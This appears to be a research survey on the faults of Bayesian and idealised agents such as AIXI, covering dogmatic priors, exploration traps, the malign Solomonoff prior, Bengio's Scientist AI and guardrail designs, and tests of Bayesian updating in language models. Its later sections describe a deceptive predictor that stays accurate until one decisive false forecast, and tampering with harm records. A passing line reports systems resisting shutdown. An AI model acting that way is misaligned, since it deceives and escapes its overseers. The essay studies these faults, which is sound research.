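When Alice has a low card, she would like to show it. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high. An updateless agent keeps the low card hidden and, on average, loses half as much as an agent that shows it.

This advice is only as good as the beliefs the agent had at the start. A Bayesian with a complete prior can plan for every situation in advance, but a bounded agent will meet possibilities it has never considered. A logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything, so it would be foolish to commit to a plan based on them. Demski and colleagues want an agent that ignores later information only when it has a good reason to. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, the agent first watches some practice tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If the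 predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay as long as the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay regardless. Nobody yet knows how to get this behaviour from an agent that is also still learning mathematics.

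Updateless agents also face the original difficulty. They still compare policies by the utility they expect if they adopt each one. If such an agent already knows which policy it will adopt, the expected utilities of the others are undefined.

### Beliefs or decision procedures?

A defender of Bayesian reasoning can say that none of these choices shows anything wrong with the agent's beliefs. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's beliefs are true, and its mistake is using them to predict what it would get by choosing differently. On this view, the agent should keep its Bayesian beliefs but choose using separate estimates of what each action would cause. Causal decision theory works this way, and AIXI in effect does too, because its hypotheses are programs that accept any action as input.

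This is a fair account of the five-and-ten problem, but it doesn't explain where the separate estimates come from. Demski and Garrabrant observe that when we describe a decision problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so we can imagine putting a different agent in its place. The agent itself sees only what it actually does and cannot observe how the world depends on its choice. People take the 10 dollars, apparently by thinking only about the money and ignoring what a strange choice would imply about them. Nobody has turned this into a general rule for an agent that is also reasoning about copies or predictions of itself.

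Demski has also argued that an agent is open to a Dutch book if its estimate of what an action would cause differs from what it expects conditional on taking that action. Suppose it estimates that an action would cause a gain of $10, but expects to gain only $4 conditional on taking it. Before choosing, it will sell for $5 a ticket that pays whatever the action earns, with the sale cancelled if it doesn't act. When it chooses, it will pay $9 to get the ticket back as part of taking the action. It loses $4 if it acts, and the bookie can add a small side bet so that it also loses if it doesn't. If that is right, the concern for consistency that supports Bayesian belief also favours judging actions by conditional probabilities, the method that led the agent at the bridge to stay where it was.

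Other researchers prefer to judge an agent by its results. A learning agent with good performance guarantees would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept it from crossing a safe bridge, and it might never need a theory of what would have happened otherwise. Demski accepts that this could work in practice, but the approach doesn't settle how an agent that reasons about its own logic should think about the bridge.

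## Which faults remain even with unlimited computation?

AIXI has unlimited computation, since its definition adds up the results of every program, however long each one takes. It can still fail to learn to act well, even in very simple computable worlds, because it gathers evidence only where its prior makes that look worthwhile.

### Priors that enforce a habit

Switching universal machines changes a predictor's total number of errors on a computable sequence by only a limited amount, because a program of fixed length can translate between any two machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no similar guarantee. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow the policy unless the policy's expected future reward becomes very low.

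They start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and a policy $\pi$. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. For some small number $\varepsilon$, the new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The weights needn't sum to one, because only their ratio affects the agent's choices. Every computable environment keeps a positive weight, so realizability still holds. But while the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the probability of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, so AIXI follows $\pi$ whenever it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. The two players of matching pennies stuck to their routines because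 of the same kind of dogmatic prior.

Suppose an agent can either stay where it is, which gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, or leave, which in fact gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to leaving having this result and 0.9 to leaving giving zero reward forever.

| Action | Reward per step if leaving is good | Reward per step if leaving is disastrous | Expected reward per step |
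|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent stays and receives 0.5, as both hypotheses predicted, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. After a million steps the table is still the same. The agent has predicted every reward perfectly and received half the reward it could have. It would leave only if the reward for staying were below 0.1.

In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the construction to smaller classes of environments. The thesis pairs each environment with a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but penalizes any departure from it, and then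 shifts most of the prior's weight to the copies.

We can't easily dismiss these examples by saying that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind them are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. We could call a machine natural if a short program on some reference machine can simulate it, but then we would have to choose the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the weights assigned to them never converge.

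Some agents avoid these faults because they or their environments have special properties. In bit prediction, an agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds under any universal prior, because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices. A Bayesian agent that plans further and further ahead learns to act optimally in a class of environments where it can always return to any earlier state.

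### When a sensible prior stops exploration

An agent can miss a better action even without a strange prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that this step never comes. It spreads the remaining probability over the possible steps, with 1/4 on step 0, 1/12 on step 1, 1/24 on step 2 and so on. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before.

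At step 0, the agent has good reason to try the uncertain action. If the action yields a reward, the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't, the agent loses one step's reward and is left with a value of 0.45. The expected value of trying it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action.

Suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will ever pay is now 1/103, so another attempt is worth at most

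$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

The agent takes the safe action, which teaches it nothing new, so it never tries the other action again. By the same calculation, it would stop trying after any failure from step 9 onwards. If the other action starts to give reward at step 101, the agent will get half the available reward from then on. More computation wouldn't help, because the agent has already made the best choice given its prior.

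### Asymptotic optimality

One can ask instead that an agent eventually act well in every environment it considers possible. Let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn in the environment $\mu$ after the history $h$, and let $V^\pi_\mu(h)$ be what the agent's own policy $\pi$ will earn. Both are averages that give later rewards less weight. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, as the history gets longer,

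$$V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) \to 0$$

in every environment in the class. The strong version requires this with probability one. The weak version requires it only of the average shortfall over time, and optimality "in mean" requires the expected shortfall to tend to zero.

Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal over the computable environments. Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, does better. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that it is asymptotically optimal in mean if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The posterior probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how well the best policy for that environment works. If another hypothesis predicts higher reward, the agent will eventually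 draw that one too and find out whether it is right.

This exploration can lose many points. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first pays slightly less than 1 every time, and exactly one of the others pays 1. With 1,000 others, 1,000 rounds to play and a first machine that pays 0.999, a Bayesian agent always plays the first machine and finishes 1 point behind someone who knew which machine was best. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and finishes about 500 points behind.

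Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it can keep making checks that reduce its reward forever, though less and less often. Inq, a later agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more, is strongly optimal if it discounts later rewards at a steady rate.

### Traps

Asymptotic optimality measures an agent only against what it can still achieve. An agent that falls into an inescapable pit becomes optimal at once, because every policy does equally badly there. Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with one that knew the environment from the start. No agent can keep its regret low in every environment that has traps. If one of two unmarked doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, even an agent with unlimited computation can only guess. Leike and colleagues prove that a Thompson sampler's regret per step tends to zero if the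 sampler can always recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets some mild conditions.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that without such an assumption, asymptotic optimality is dangerous. Suppose an agent has pressed a button a few times. Some computable environment is identical to the real one so far, except that one more press would bring the highest possible reward forever. A strongly optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must press again, and the same argument applies after every press. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 presses and no chance of surviving forever.

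The agent avoids destruction only if it permanently loses access to anything that could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities first. Their theorem assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, but the known asymptotically optimal agents are destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption. A slightly weaker result holds for weak optimality.

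The paper considers it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great. One of its authors made a similar choice as a child. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he didn't test it, even though it bothered him that he would never know.

"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proposes an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be human. Mentee asks the mentor to act more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask. The mentor doesn't have to be very good at the task but must avoid traps.

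| Agent | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Highest average reward under its own prior | May never discover a better action |
| Thompson sampling | Expected shortfall tends to zero | Destruction or incapacitation if traps remain within reach |
| Inq | Shortfall tends to zero with probability one | The same |
| Mentee | At least as good as its mentor in the long run | Needs a mentor who avoids traps |

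These are all idealised agents that can compute as much as they like.

### Reasoners inside the prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior might be open to manipulation by intelligent beings inside the programs it includes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. Suppose we feed a camera's data to a Solomonoff predictor and base important decisions on its forecasts.

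1. The prior weights programs by length and ignores how long they run. A program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years can therefore have a large weight if its laws and starting point are simple. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could describe a universe in which intelligent life evolves.
2. A civilisation in such a universe discovers how simple its physics is. It concludes that Solomonoff predictors elsewhere include its universe among their hypotheses.
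3. It works out which parts of its universe such a program might read as output, such as the state of one cell in a grid, and takes control of them.
4. It simulates worlds where people use the prior to make important decisions, and outputs the data that their predictors will see.
5. At a decisive moment, it outputs a false prediction that serves its own goals.

The honest hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads the signal from our camera. Picking out that camera from everything else takes many bits. The civilisation can save some of those bits by aiming only at predictors worth influencing. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand matters. If these guesses are right, the saving is 30 to 40 bits. If the deceptive hypothesis were 5 bits shorter than the honest one, it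 would have 32 times the weight, or 97% of their combined weight. Both hypotheses predict the camera's signal perfectly until the decisive moment, so no earlier evidence could change this ratio.

A common objection is that a program that predicts well and then gives deliberately false predictions must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the deception is not written into the program but follows from the inhabitants' reasoning, just as our plans follow from the laws of physics without being part of them. Another objection is that civilisations with different goals would cancel out each other's influence. But a single very simple universe might have most of the weight, or the civilisations might take turns by lottery.

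Michael Cohen raises a more serious objection in a discussion with Christiano under *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants can study their universe's physics, but nothing they observe reveals which events the program copies to its output. In Cohen's example, the program has 80 output instructions with three options each, which makes about $10^{38}$ combinations. However clever the inhabitants are, they can only guess. Christiano answers that an ordinary camera is also a very unlikely thing for a program to read from. The inhabitants could write their message in many places at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe, and ignore any output they can't control. The answer depends on whether simple output rules are more likely to pick out our camera or something a civilisation could control, which nobody has calculated.

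In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth partly withdraws his earlier objection that if the best available reasoning makes it likely that we are in a simulation, we should take that seriously, and there is nothing malign about it. He now argues that the Solomonoff prior ignores our knowledge that any predictor is a physical object in its universe, put there by someone who wants predictions. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star. The honest hypothesis therefore has to use bits to specify a place with predictors in it. The deceptive hypothesis needs almost no extra bits for this, because its civilisation only cares about such places. On this account, the fault comes from treating the agent as outside its world, as AIXI does.

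Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. The argument that it is malign assumes a simple universe that develops intelligent life fairly early, with vast computing power and inhabitants who care a great deal about universes they will never see. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against the hypothesis. Wei Dai replied that the simulators could keep starting new simulations that match everything we have seen so far, so their weight might not fall.

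### Does the argument depend on unlimited computation?

With the exact Solomonoff prior, unlimited computation makes the problem worse, because hypotheses can simulate universes within universes without any penalty for the computation they use. This suggests a limit on running time would help. A commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The predictor would keep the usual bound on its total loss relative to any program within those limits.

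Other commenters reply that a time limit would also exclude the honest hypothesis, because simulating our universe takes an enormous amount of computation. The best remaining program might be an efficient predictor with its own prior and possibly its own goals. Such a program could predict correctly for years and then make one deliberately false prediction, because the loss bound limits the total loss but not when the losses occur.

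*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a question on LessWrong, raises a different difficulty. The inhabitants of a computable universe can't compute the exact Solomonoff prior, so they can't work out exactly what it will predict. If our predictor uses an approximation, its hypotheses must take less computation to run than the approximation. Any inhabitants of those hypotheses could then model us only with a cruder approximation, which would contain a cruder one still. A reply suggests assuming that whoever built the approximation did it well, since we can often predict competent people's results without knowing their methods.

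David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the Solomonoff prior isn't essential to the problem. If so, a finite agent could face the same problem if it took seriously the possibility that it was in a simulation. Neither side has proved its case yet. Unlike Pascal's mugging, the problem would remain even if utilities had an upper limit, because the deceptive hypothesis is supposed to be probable.

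### Is being best on average enough?

Defenders of AIXI can point out that none of this affects its original guarantee, which is that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Genewein and colleagues still treat AIXI's theory as a well-understood endpoint for machine intelligence.

Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, and any margin we choose, there is a universal prior under which the policy scores within that margin of the best possible. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can also score close to the worst possible when judged by another universal prior. A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in one. Every policy meets this standard, because some environment rewards that policy and punishes any other as soon as it acts differently. How much AIXI's optimality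 guarantee matters therefore depends on how well we can justify its prior.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, try to supply such reasons for prediction. They start from the claim that data alone can't justify a forecast. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range, and we have seen only that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About $3 \times 10^{20}$ functions fit these observations, with equal numbers of them giving each of the 19 possible values at 0. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because using it to predict the next problem also requires an assumption beyond the data.

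They propose favouring predictors that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them using whatever information is already at hand. They call this information the vantage point and write it as $q$. It might include everything on the web, and the programs that make up the Solomonoff prior $M^q$ can look up anything in it. Let $L$ be the total logarithmic loss on the data $x$, and let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with code $p$. Apart from a constant that depends only on the universal machine,

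$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; \log \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

where $M^{p,q}$ can look up the rival's code as well. The right-hand side measures how much that code already contained about the data. A rival with a record of 1,000 coin tosses in its code can beat $M^q$ by about 1,000 bits on those tosses, but nobody could have written it without knowing the results. If a rival has a million bits of code that contain nothing about the data beyond what is in $q$, it can win by no more than the constant. The older bound, based on the length of the rival's code, would have allowed a million bits.

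For prediction, this is a good answer to the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary. Anyone with a better machine can put its description into $q$. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than $M^q$, not that $M^q$ will predict well.

The theorem doesn't answer the objection about action, because it compares forecasts of the data that actually arrive, and an agent's choices affect which data those are. The agent that always stays predicts every reward correctly, so no rival can beat its forecasts. A dogmatic prior also makes predictions only slightly worse. Since $\xi'$ is at least $\varepsilon/2$ times $\xi$, an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ loses at most 7.6 bits more than the original on any sequence of percepts, but its behaviour can be almost as bad as possible. This gap between prediction and action also limits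 how far the theorem answers Christiano's argument. If a deceptive hypothesis has 97% of the weight and makes one false prediction, the predictor loses about 5 bits. That loss hardly changes the total, but the false prediction could determine the one choice that mattered.

A vantage point may still help an agent act. If its records show that a thousand others left and were well rewarded, the hypothesis that leaving is disastrous needs an exception for this agent. If the exception took 20 extra bits to write, it would make the hypothesis about a million times less probable. The agent could then learn from other people's risks, much as Mentee does. But the exception is short on some universal machines, and records can't help with actions that nobody has tried.

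## Do systems that only approximate Bayesian reasoning share these faults?

Nobody can build AIXI, and the AI systems in use today are at most roughly Bayesian. The theorems would still matter for them if becoming more capable meant becoming more like a Bayesian agent. One reason to expect this is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility seems open to losses that a competent agent would avoid.

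### Does competence require expected utility?

Suppose a trader prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny to swap any of these for one they prefer. If they start with an apple, then after three trades they have the apple back and are three pennies poorer. A series of trades like this is called a money pump. It exploits inconsistent preferences in the way a Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs.

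A theorem of decision theory connects such preferences with expected utility. An agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
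- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed arguments of roughly this form: a money pump threatens anyone who breaks any of these axioms, developers will keep improving their systems until nobody can pump them, and the systems will therefore behave like expected-utility maximisers. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects each step.

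Nobody has found a money pump that works against agents who violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and still pay a penny when the risk is one in a billion. The penny does remove a real risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed to lose, even though paying it looks foolish.

Competition doesn't reliably remove the other weaknesses either. Bales imagines a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences are circular, like the trader's. Companies face fierce competition and still vote this way. A money pump does harm only if someone knows about the circular preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Someone like that could also cheat an agent that satisfies all four axioms, for example by knowing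 more about the stock market. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation that the agent could use for something else. Even an AI system designing its own successor might not want to remove the circle, because if it prefers C to A, it wouldn't want a successor that pays to swap C for A.

Bales's last objection is that the conclusion predicts nothing. We can describe the fruit trader as an expected-utility maximiser who values a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so the argument needs independent evidence about what preferences capable systems will have.

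Bales still expects some pressure towards expected utility, mainly in situations that a system meets often or where others could actually exploit it. That seems right, but the pressure wouldn't make the system fully Bayesian. Bales assumes that the agent has probabilities, and the four axioms don't specify how it should update them on new evidence or require its hypotheses to include the truth. The agent that swings forever between two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin can satisfy all four.

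### Scientist AI

Some researchers have set out to build Bayesian systems. Monte Carlo AIXI is one such system, for small games. Yoshua Bengio is trying to build one for general questions about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories about the causes of the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. The prior favours short theories, much as Solomonoff's does.

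No computer can average over every theory, so a neural network would learn to estimate the result. According to Bengio and colleagues, the training objective has one best solution, the Bayesian posterior, so a larger network with more training should come closer to it. The network can train on data simulated from the system's own theories, so computing power limits it more than the supply of real data does. In current systems, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues see more deception as computation increases.

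This addresses approximation error, but the convergence result holds only in the limit, and Bengio and colleagues explain why convergence could be slow. They compare searching for good theories to searching for all the world's mountains with very poor sight and only an altimeter. Until the searcher has stood everywhere, there could be another mountain. As a partial remedy, they propose giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. Like Putnam's scientists, the system would then take some of its hypotheses from outside its own method.

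A limited network would also favour theories that need little computation. The equations of quantum physics are short, but working out what they imply for a large molecule takes too much computation, so the network would rely on the approximations of chemistry. Its working list of theories would then contain useful but false theories instead of the true ones.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and state its assumptions. One is realizability, which means that at least one causal model with positive prior probability must be correct. They defend this assumption by arguing that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is broad enough for every known scientific theory. They also require the data to keep revealing more about the causes at work. AIXI with a dogmatic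 prior fails because it stops gathering such data. A predictor that doesn't choose its own data can't fail this way, but someone else must then gather evidence about untried actions.

The posterior that Bengio and colleagues target also keeps part of logical omniscience. It may give probability 1 to any deductive consequence of the data, such as a proven theorem, but the network need not recognise those consequences. They assume that the network's answers approach the posterior's on nearly all the questions people ask it, and leave measuring the remaining gap to future work. Like someone with a limit-computable prior, a user couldn't tell how good the current estimate is.

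### Forecasts that change the world

The 2026 design does have an answer to the lamp that lights whenever the forecast for "on" is below one half. It treats releasing a forecast as an action, and trains the network to predict what would happen after each possible release. Asked what the lamp would do if the system released a forecast of 0.3, the network can correctly answer "on". A separate program then looks for a forecast $q$ that would still be right after its release:

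$$q = Q\big(\text{on} \mid \text{do}(\text{release } q)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the network's probability, and "do" marks something the system makes happen rather than observes. No such $q$ exists for the lamp, so the program can either pick the forecast with the smallest error or release nothing. The best forecast is one half. The lamp then stays off, so the error is also one half.

This system improves on an agent that treats the lamp as a coin, because it has an exact model of how the lamp works and can explain to its users why no forecast is right. But the remedy covers only forecasts that the system releases. If an engineer wires the lamp to the network's internal estimate, as in the original example, the remedy fails even when the system releases no forecast.

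Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would make serious harm too likely if people used it. Take all the predictors with about the same training loss and find the share that are dangerous. Let $R$ be the largest such share at any level of loss, and let $C$ be the most by which training could multiply it. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

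If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that $R$ is tiny because a harmful plan would need many errors that fit together, and that $C$ is modest because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its forecasts.

The bound measures harm using the same posterior that the network is trained to match, so it offers no protection if that posterior is wrong. If most of the posterior's weight were on a deceptive hypothesis of the kind Christiano describes, a perfectly trained predictor would repeat the deceptive forecast, and the calculation could still classify it as safe. Bengio and colleagues expect a broad prior to give little weight to mechanisms capable of elaborate harm, but this is an assumption, and the two sides of that dispute disagree about something close to it.

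### A guardrail with a guarantee

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), shows where realizability enters. It examines when a Bayesian system can safely approve another system's actions. The proposed guardrail keeps a list of plausible theories, dropping a theory only if its posterior is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all the likelier ones. It then blocks an action if any theory on the list implies that the action is too dangerous.

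They prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays on the list forever. As long as it does, the guardrail never underestimates the danger. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, and it works even if the data change over time.

The drawback is that the agent may become too cautious. In their experiment, an agent plays ten slot machines, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features pay. If a single payout is too large, the machine explodes and the game ends. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ below about 1 in 20,000. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds, guardrails with $\alpha$ near zero blocked almost everything, which kept the agent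 alive but earned it little. With $\alpha$ near one, they blocked little and the agent often died. For values in between, they did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates.

The experiment satisfies realizability by construction, since the true list is always among the 1,024. Without realizability, the guarantee fails even in a simple case. Suppose harm follows whenever a fair coin lands heads, but the guardrail includes only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is three in four or one in four. After five more tails than heads, the three-in-four hypothesis has a posterior of 0.4%. A guardrail with $\alpha$ at 1% drops it and estimates the risk at 25%, half the true figure. A smaller $\alpha$ only delays the mistake, because the excess of tails will eventually reach any size.

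Bengio and colleagues also point out that the theories "this signal means that harm occurred" and "this signal means that someone recorded harm" make the same predictions until the recording fails, so no earlier evidence can separate them. Their guardrail can at least keep both theories in its calculations and treat tampering with the record as a harm in itself. They hope that later work will need only theories that describe part of the world, which is also the aim of infra-Bayesianism.

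### Do language models update by Bayes' rule?

Large language models learn to predict text, and nobody programs them to use Bayes' rule. But they can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without further training, and several researchers have suggested that this is approximately Bayesian inference. Genewein and colleagues go further and describe training on internet-scale data as a limited approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale.

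Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea with the martingale property. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's forecast shouldn't change on average when the Bayesian imagines further data. For example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 after one head. Imagining another toss raises this to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and lowers it to 1/2 otherwise, and the average is

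$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The reflection principle likewise requires an agent's current beliefs to match the average of the beliefs it expects to hold tomorrow. This property matters in practice if, say, a drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest. A model without it would in effect treat the results it made up as new evidence.

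Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with artificial data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held when a model generated a short run of data, but the forecasts drifted over longer runs. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian.

That conclusion holds only for Bayesians who are sure that the order of the data is irrelevant. A Bayesian who suspected that the data might alternate would fail the same test. In a weaker sense, any language model is Bayesian about text, because its probabilities for each next word fix a probability for every possible text, and each forecast is one of these probabilities conditioned on the words so far. As with Bales's fruit trader, this description would fit any behaviour, so it explains very little.

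Other researchers ask models to state or imply probabilities for claims and check whether those probabilities are consistent with each other. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families before any training as assistants, and found that the larger and more capable ones changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. Models can still be inconsistent in cases that are easy to check. In one of the studies repeated in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99% of GPT-4o's answers implied that the evidence was impossible under one of two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires a probability of 100% for the other hypothesis, but about a quarter of the model's final probabilities were below 95%.

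*BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, by giving them evidence over several turns of conversation. Larger models were better at inferring an unknown quantity, and sometimes matched the exact Bayesian answer. But their forecasts that depended on that quantity didn't reliably improve. A Bayesian agent has no such gap, because it computes its forecasts from its beliefs.

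Asking a language model to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule doesn't ensure that it will. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict after hearing from a prosecutor or a defender. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, and the remaining deviations persisted when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update within a conversation. This is compatible with the earlier finding that larger models do better, since a model can improve and still violate the rule.

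*From Prompts to Posteriors* suggests giving models tools for the Bayesian calculation. Linlu Qiu and colleagues instead trained models to imitate a Bayesian program (*Nature Communications*, 2026). Both methods should reduce arithmetic errors, but neither supplies a missing hypothesis. A tool applies Bayes' rule only to the hypotheses the model gives it, and training a model to imitate a Bayesian program does not teach it to consider hypotheses the program leaves out.

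These experiments mostly measure approximation error, which is how far a model's answers are from what Bayes' rule gives for hypotheses the researchers fixed in advance. Neither a perfect score nor a poor one shows whether a model would swing between two wrong hypotheses. The persuasion games come closest to testing for a structural fault, since a one-sided speaker chooses the evidence the model receives. But the possible verdicts are fixed from the start, so the games don't test whether a speaker can mislead a model by introducing new possibilities.

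### Not Bayesian enough to fail?

Working systems may avoid some of these faults because they aren't strictly Bayesian. Demski's manipulator relies on an agent that multiplies its odds by exactly the right factor every time it hears a theorem, and a language model may not respond that way. An agent with only two hypotheses about a coin can't consider a third, such as that the coin is fair, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably read about fair coins. Developers can also notice a failure and retrain the model, which is a way of adding hypotheses from outside.

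Other faults don't depend on Bayes' rule. Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor, so for any language model, some program prints a sequence the model never learns to predict, and retraining the model only changes which sequence that is. Likewise, two language models can't each predict the other by running it in full, and no forecaster can predict the lamp. How often a system meets such cases in ordinary use is an open question.

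The other reading is that working systems have the remaining faults in untested forms. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives one reason to take this seriously. Agents built on language models predict their own actions along with everything else, as joint AIXI does. Developers then usually train them further by rewarding success, so their actions no longer follow the forecasts they first learned. Joint AIXI's guarantees fail when something other than its own forecasts picks its actions, but nobody has proved that the same happens to a neural network.

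Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, made an early case for the second reading. Casper hypothesizes that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting decision-making weakness that does little harm in ordinary situations but causes obvious blunders in rare ones. In one example, the agent can take one of two boxes. A predictor has put 3 dollars in the box it expects the agent to leave and a loss of 1 dollar in the box it expects the agent to take. An agent that treats the contents as fixed will reason that the boxes are worth 2 dollars together, so the better one must be worth at least 1 dollar on average. It therefore keeps playing, even though it loses a dollar each time.

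Casper hoped that some weaknesses would be useful, such as a willingness to be switched off even when this conflicts with the system's goals. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper cites evidence of systems resisting shutdown before they have finished a task, which suggests that this weakness is hard to instil. There is better evidence for Casper's general idea that a very capable system can still have weaknesses an opponent can exploit. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games. It won by luring KataGo into blunders, and human players can learn to do the same. This weakness is in how KataGo reads the board rather than in its decision theory, but it survived an enormous amount of training because ordinary opponents never exposed it.

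Researchers could look for the Bayesian faults in the same way, for instance by trying Demski's attack on a language model with an unproved conjecture and theorems the model doesn't recognise. If the model's confidence in the conjecture kept falling, and recovered only when it learned that the theorems were true anyway, it would have the fault without being strictly Bayesian.
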